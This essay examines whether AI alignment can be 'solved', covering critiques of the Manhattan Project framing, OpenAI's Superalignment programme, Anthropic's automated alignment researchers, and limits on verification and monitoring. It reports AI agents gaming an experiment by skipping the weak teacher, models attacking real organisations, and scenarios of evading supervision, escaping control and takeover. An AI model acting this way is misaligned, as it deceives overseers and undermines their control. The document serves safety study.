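Christiano uses "alignment" for what one AI system is trying to do, while Kulveit and colleagues also use it for how well a whole economy serves people. Yet people often speak of "solving the alignment problem" as if it were a single job that could be finished. Friederich and Dung (2026), philosophers at Bochum and Groningen, object to this in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*. The Manhattan Project had one technical goal, to build an atomic bomb, and a test in the New Mexico desert showed that its scientists had reached it. Friederich and Dung find that discussions of AI often assume that alignment is binary, is a natural kind, is mainly a scientific and engineering problem, is realistically achievable, or can be clearly operationalized. They argue that each of these assumptions may be false, and that the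 framing may bias society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible.

### The five assumptions

A binary property is one that a system either has or lacks. Alignment doesn't look binary in the 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, since each model behaved better than the other on some measure. But a property that comes in degrees can still have a threshold that matters. Steel cables vary in strength, for example, but a lift falls if its cable is too weak to hold it. People who fear an AI takeover care about a threshold of this kind, although nobody knows where it lies, and it will probably rise as AI systems become more capable.

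A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying nature, however people classify them. The standard example is gold. Every sample has the same kind of atom, which explains its colour, weight and resistance to rust, so a chemist who studies one ring learns about all gold. Weeds share only the fact that gardeners don't want them, so no single discovery will get rid of them all. Jha and colleagues' three meanings of alignment suggest that misalignment is more like weeds. Emergent misalignment is evidence for the opposite view, because training a model to write insecure code can also make it deceptive about other things, which would be unlikely if the two failures had nothing in common inside the network. Dung, in a separate manuscript, distinguishes several concepts of alignment but considers at least some strands of experimental alignment research unified enough for philosophers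 of science to study fruitfully.

Whether alignment is mainly a technical problem depends on which version of it one means. Getting a system to try to do what its operator wants is largely technical, but deciding whose wishes should prevail, or how much risk of losing control to accept in exchange for a cure for cancer, is not.

Operationalizing a concept means specifying which measurement or test would show that it applies. This is difficult for alignment because behavioural tests can reveal that a system is scheming but can hardly confirm that it isn't. That also makes it harder to call a solution achievable, since people can't safely say they have found one if they can't recognise it.

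A field can do without some of these assumptions. Cancer is many diseases, and doctors count a treatment as a success if it lengthens lives, so curing cancer is neither binary nor a single problem. Cancer research is still largely technical, and clinical trials measure its progress clearly. If alignment differed from the assumptions only in those same two ways, it would resemble medicine more than the Manhattan Project, but it would still be reasonable to work on. Lacking a clear test of progress would be a more serious problem.

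### The effect on policy

Some writers use the Manhattan Project to argue for building more powerful AI. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the analogy with calls for a pause, because the original project "didn't seek to decelerate the construction of atomic weaponry, but to master it". Its author wants the American government to build models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that may be dangerous, to learn about their capabilities years in advance. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal recommends a similar initiative that would prioritise alignment research and keep America's technological lead.

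Framing alignment as one problem to be solved could encourage haste, because it implies that companies can carry on developing AI while more money and talent bring the solution nearer. But if every more capable system brings new alignment work, the pace of development itself affects safety, because that work has to keep up.

But people can also use the same picture to argue for stopping. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also treats alignment as binary when it calls for all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The two camps differ mainly over whether a solution is close, so assuming that one is achievable probably affects policy more than assuming that alignment is all-or-nothing. Friederich and Dung's claim that the framing *may* bias decisions is plausible, but a few articles can't show that it has.

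The framing may also affect who gets money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, points to OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and to $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment-focused safety research. This funding is evidence that the funders prioritize alignment, but not that they would otherwise have given the money to work on institutions.

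### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a programme close to the picture Friederich and Dung criticise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and set a goal of solving the core technical challenges within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the programme 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far.

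The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them.

| Assumption | OpenAI's position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Binary | Spoke of solving the problem, but also planned for ending up without high confidence in its solutions |
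| Natural kind | Asked one question about all systems much smarter than humans |
| Mainly technical | "Fundamentally a machine learning problem", though managing the risks would also take new institutions |
| Achievable | Called the problem tractable and gave it four years, without guaranteeing success |
| Clearly operationalizable | Cited "increasingly useful metrics for progress", but named no score that would count as success |

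OpenAI explained in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Success would then depend more on people's judgment than on a physical test like the Manhattan Project's bomb test. The requirement is sensible, since mathematicians also accept a long proof only after other experts have checked it. But it makes whether the problem counts as solved depend on who belongs to the community and how demanding they are, and a superintelligent system might be very good at producing convincing arguments.

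OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. The programme was less than a year into a planned four, which would have ended in July 2027, so its end is very weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. But it shows that a technical programme depends on a company's continued support, which is a reason to doubt that the problem is mainly technical.

### Weak teachers and strong students

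The team had to study how to supervise superhuman systems before any existed. Its best-known substitute for the real problem was weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors and a stronger model for the superhuman system. In the first experiments, published in late 2023, a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The stronger model generally did better than its supervisor, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers.

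Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains the usual measure, the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the student could get 90 per cent right with perfect training, the gap is 30 percentage points. A student that gets 75 per cent right after learning from the teacher has recovered half of that gap.

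A student can surpass its teacher because it already knows much of what it needs, and the teacher's examples mostly show it which task to perform. A good speller copying from someone who makes random spelling mistakes can recognize them. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake, the student may take it for part of the task. Human supervisors make many consistent mistakes, such as always giving in to cake while on a diet.

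In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. The teacher and the student were small open models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining four earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. After five more days, the copies of Claude had recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

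The automated researchers' best method, developed on chat tasks, recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, but the result fits its observation that automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

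The AI researchers also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry. The score would have gone up without the student learning anything from weak supervision, which was the experiment's only purpose.

A more general limitation is that calculating the score requires correct answers, both to mark the student and to find out how well it could have done. Nobody would have those answers for a superhuman system working on problems that people can't check. Researchers can learn which methods work where the answers are known and hope they also work elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged another difference, that a future model might detect and undermine its supervision during training. A small student model that merely lacks good examples does not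 do this.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Anthropic's researchers have also applied automated research to alignment failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks.

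For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

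Each benchmark score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the three scores with a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a difficult one.

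Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the failures in nearly all of the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, against 20 per cent for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to let agents find promising methods for people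 to refine.

The study also offers some evidence on whether alignment is a natural kind. Different failures needed different remedies. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, whereas 95 per cent of those for power seeking used comparisons between better and worse responses. Gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, and Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse. However, agents working on larger open models reduced all ten failures together. Overall, the failures look more like several related problems than the effects of one underlying cause.

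In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap using some 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising its results on the same kind of simulated audit that produced these scores. Opus 4.8 also scored only two points higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's capability index (158 against 156), and people supervising a superintelligence would face a much larger difference in capability.

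As evidence about superhuman systems, these results show that AI can quickly reduce failures that people have already described and know how to measure. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic first released the paper under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is fairer because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

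Anthropic also lacked a test for the kind of failure seen in the cybersecurity incidents. In its assessment of them, it acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that is impossible to solve within the rules, to see whether a model breaks them. The test is useful, but Anthropic thought of it only after models had attacked real organisations. With a superintelligence, people might not get to learn from the first serious failure.

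Optimising a measure can also make it less informative. Großmann cites a 2023 study in which training a model to score ever higher with a reward model first improved its answers and then made them worse, as judged by a more trustworthy standard. Benchmarks that the agents never see offer some protection. But every benchmark depends on a person or another model being able to detect bad behaviour. If a superhuman system wrote a security plan with a subtle flaw, the plan might score highly only because nobody had found the flaw.

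One way to make the substitutes more informative is Chen and colleagues' proposal to train a forecaster on past generations of models. The forecaster would predict each generation's failures using only what researchers knew before that generation existed. If such forecasts kept succeeding across large jumps in capability, results on today's models would be better evidence about future models. The forecasts would still be extrapolations, but people could check how often earlier ones had been right.

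### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues that alignment is not well-defined, that it is not solvable even where someone has defined a target, and that solving it would not be enough to prevent harm. Großmann supports the first claim largely by arguing that intentions are ambiguous and that human values vary and change, points that earlier objections also relied on. For the other two claims, Großmann assumes for the sake of argument that these difficulties can be overcome.

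His claim that alignment is insufficient concerns the effects of AI on society. Besides groups of well-behaved agents that misbehave together, he describes feedback loops and thresholds. In a predictive policing study he cites, sending more police to an area led them to observe more crime there, so the software sent even more police. He also imagines a small group of hackers who would have given up on an unfamiliar computer system without an aligned assistant to explain how it worked. Each of the assistant's answers was acceptable by itself, but together they made the attack feasible.

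These are real dangers, but they don't show that alignment is an ill-posed problem. A measles vaccine has a clear purpose even though it doesn't prevent car accidents. Großmann anticipates the reply that alignment is meant only to prevent catastrophes, and answers that people can't identify every catastrophe in advance. That is a good argument for also spending on monitoring and institutions. OpenAI's 2023 announcement also said that managing the risks would require new institutions.

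### Limits on checking a program

Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable relies partly on theorems about what computers can check. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the basic one in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can give the right answer for every program.

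No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "launch". To see why, take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then prints "launch" if P finishes. With a perfect checker, we could test the new program and learn whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

Ayushi Agarwal extended results of this kind to alignment in 2026. According to Großmann, she proved that no procedure can always decide whether an AI system capable of any computation has a given alignment property on every possible input. For simpler networks, in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers, a procedure exists, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time every known method takes can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. For example, if each of 300 units can be on or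 off, there can be up to 2^300 combinations to consider, a number with 91 digits.

However, these theorems are about checkers that must handle every possible program, and a developer can choose which program to build. Suppose she adds a final step to P that deletes the word "launch" from whatever it prints. She then knows that the finished program will never print it, even if she knows nothing else about P. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because she needed a proof about only one program, which she had designed to be easy to check.

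A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "cannot tell". It will then reject some harmless programs but need never approve a harmful one. Many compilers, which translate code into a form the machine can run, already work this way. They reject any program if they can't confirm that its data types fit together, including some programs that would have run without error.

Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out useful checks on neural networks either. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, but they also verified several properties of real 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions.

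Großmann acknowledges that his theorems describe worst cases and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. He argues that worst cases are the right ones to consider for a general guarantee in open-ended conditions. This is fair, but it makes his conclusion narrower than his paper's title suggests. The theorems rule out a universal certificate of alignment, but leave open whether developers could build a particular capable system together with a proof about it.

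Doing that for a modern language model would be extremely difficult. Training produces billions of weights that aren't arranged to be easy to check. A proof also needs an exact statement of the property, and no one has a formal definition of "never deceives anyone". The deleted word is a small example of this difficulty. The program can still print "begin the attack", even though it can no longer mention the launch of a harmless new product.

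The same trade-off limits monitoring. Großmann cites a 2021 proof that no monitor can always decide whether an action by a sufficiently powerful system will cause harm. A monitor could block every action it can't confirm is safe, but it might then block most of the useful work. These theorems don't settle the practical question of how much usefulness people would have to give up for a given amount of safety.

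Großmann also points out that rare failures add up. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a million uses would produce a thousand failures. This would be tolerable if the failures were bad restaurant recommendations, but not if they were attempts to escape control, especially if an escaped system could copy itself. Showing by testing alone that such attempts are rare enough would take an enormous number of trials, and the trials would have to resemble the system's actual use.

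### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024, called Guaranteed Safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system will meet the specification. The guarantee holds only if the model of the world and the specification are good enough.

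This condition can matter more than the proof. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, and nobody can say what would happen in that case, the overall chance of disaster could be as high as

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001,

or just over 1 per cent. Making the proof a thousand times stricter would barely change this. Testing the world model more thoroughly might.

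For a lift or a medical pump, engineers know the relevant physics well and can restrict where the device operates. A general assistant is much harder to verify. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that depends on a closely related interaction may later appear, or may already exist unnoticed. A verifier can only check for dangers that its world model includes.

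Großmann treats this as a serious weakness, and for open-ended systems it is. But people can still use a conditional guarantee to see which assumptions to test and when to stop relying on it. Its explicitly added assumptions also make the problem well-posed, as the shopper's extra assumption did.

### What would count as a solution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem in a way that doesn't require a universal certificate. He is concerned with superintelligent agents that can plan over long periods and would be able to seek power. On his account, people have solved the problem if they build such agents, avoid a takeover that flagrantly violates the intentions and interests of the agents' designers or users, and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. A significant part of those benefits must come from the agents themselves.

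| Outcome | Dangerous superintelligent agents exist | Bad takeover | Main benefits of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem avoided | No | No | Possibly, by other means |
| Problem handled, with major loss | Yes | No | No |
| Problem handled, without major loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Problem solved | Yes | No | Yes, a significant part of them from the agents |

By this definition, people are currently avoiding the problem. Carlsmith thinks they might keep avoiding it and still get many of the benefits, perhaps by using large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat smarter than humans. They would then need a way to make sure nobody built the more dangerous kind later.

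Under the definition, keeping a superintelligence under control and getting good work out of it would count as a solution even if the system didn't share human values. Carlsmith rejects the more ambitious standard of a machine that people could trust with unlimited power. He thinks much of the traditional pessimism comes from imagining that developers must get a machine's values exactly right and can never correct it afterward.

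Carlsmith also argues that alignment becomes critical once AI systems are able to take over, because people's safety then depends on the systems not choosing to do so. People can try to avoid reaching that point, ensure that the systems won't attempt a takeover, or make attempts fail. He doesn't treat the solution as purely technical, because what a system can gain by seeking power depends on its surroundings. How much control people need over its motives changes with those surroundings.

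Carlsmith's definition accommodates Friederich and Dung's criticisms fairly well. It doesn't assume a natural kind or a purely technical solution, and it allows for different degrees of confidence and different amounts of benefit. But some of its terms are still vague, including "main benefits" and "superintelligent". And people could confirm a solution only in retrospect, since they might build the agents and enjoy the benefits for years before a takeover happened.

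A forum post, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, goes further and argues that alignment is not the sort of thing one solves. It compares alignment with raising children, staying married, keeping peace between countries and running an economy. Nobody expects research to solve marriage, for example, because people change and have to keep renegotiating. The post also asks whom AI should be aligned with, and finds fault with every candidate, from individual users and shareholders to democratic majorities. It still calls for the best possible alignment research, but favors a name such as "Successfully Navigating AI Co-evolution".

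One reader replied that most societies already have a rough answer to whom AI should serve. Capable adults make their own decisions unless they seriously harm others, so people may use AI to help themselves but not to hurt anyone else. AI companies' policies resemble this rule, which covers many everyday uses but is less helpful for decisions that affect everyone, such as how much risk of a takeover to accept. Another reader defended the technical meaning of "solving alignment", which often leaves out whom to align AI with, but conceded that this meaning might be useless.

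The comparison with marriage shows that alignment will need continuing work, but not that there is nothing to solve. An engineer can finish designing a thermostat even though the thermostat will always have to keep adjusting the room's temperature. She may even be able to prove that the room will stay within a degree of the chosen temperature, as long as the boiler works and the weather isn't too extreme. Similarly, developers might build an AI system that keeps track of what its operator wants and accepts correction when it gets this wrong. Their design could be a solution even though the operator's wishes keep changing.

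But an engineer can always replace a faulty thermostat. The post's author admits to struggling to keep ten-year-olds in line despite being smarter and more powerful than they are, and an advanced AI could be smarter and more powerful than the people overseeing it. Continual correction works only while people can still make corrections. So before a system becomes able to refuse correction, people need to know that it will accept it.
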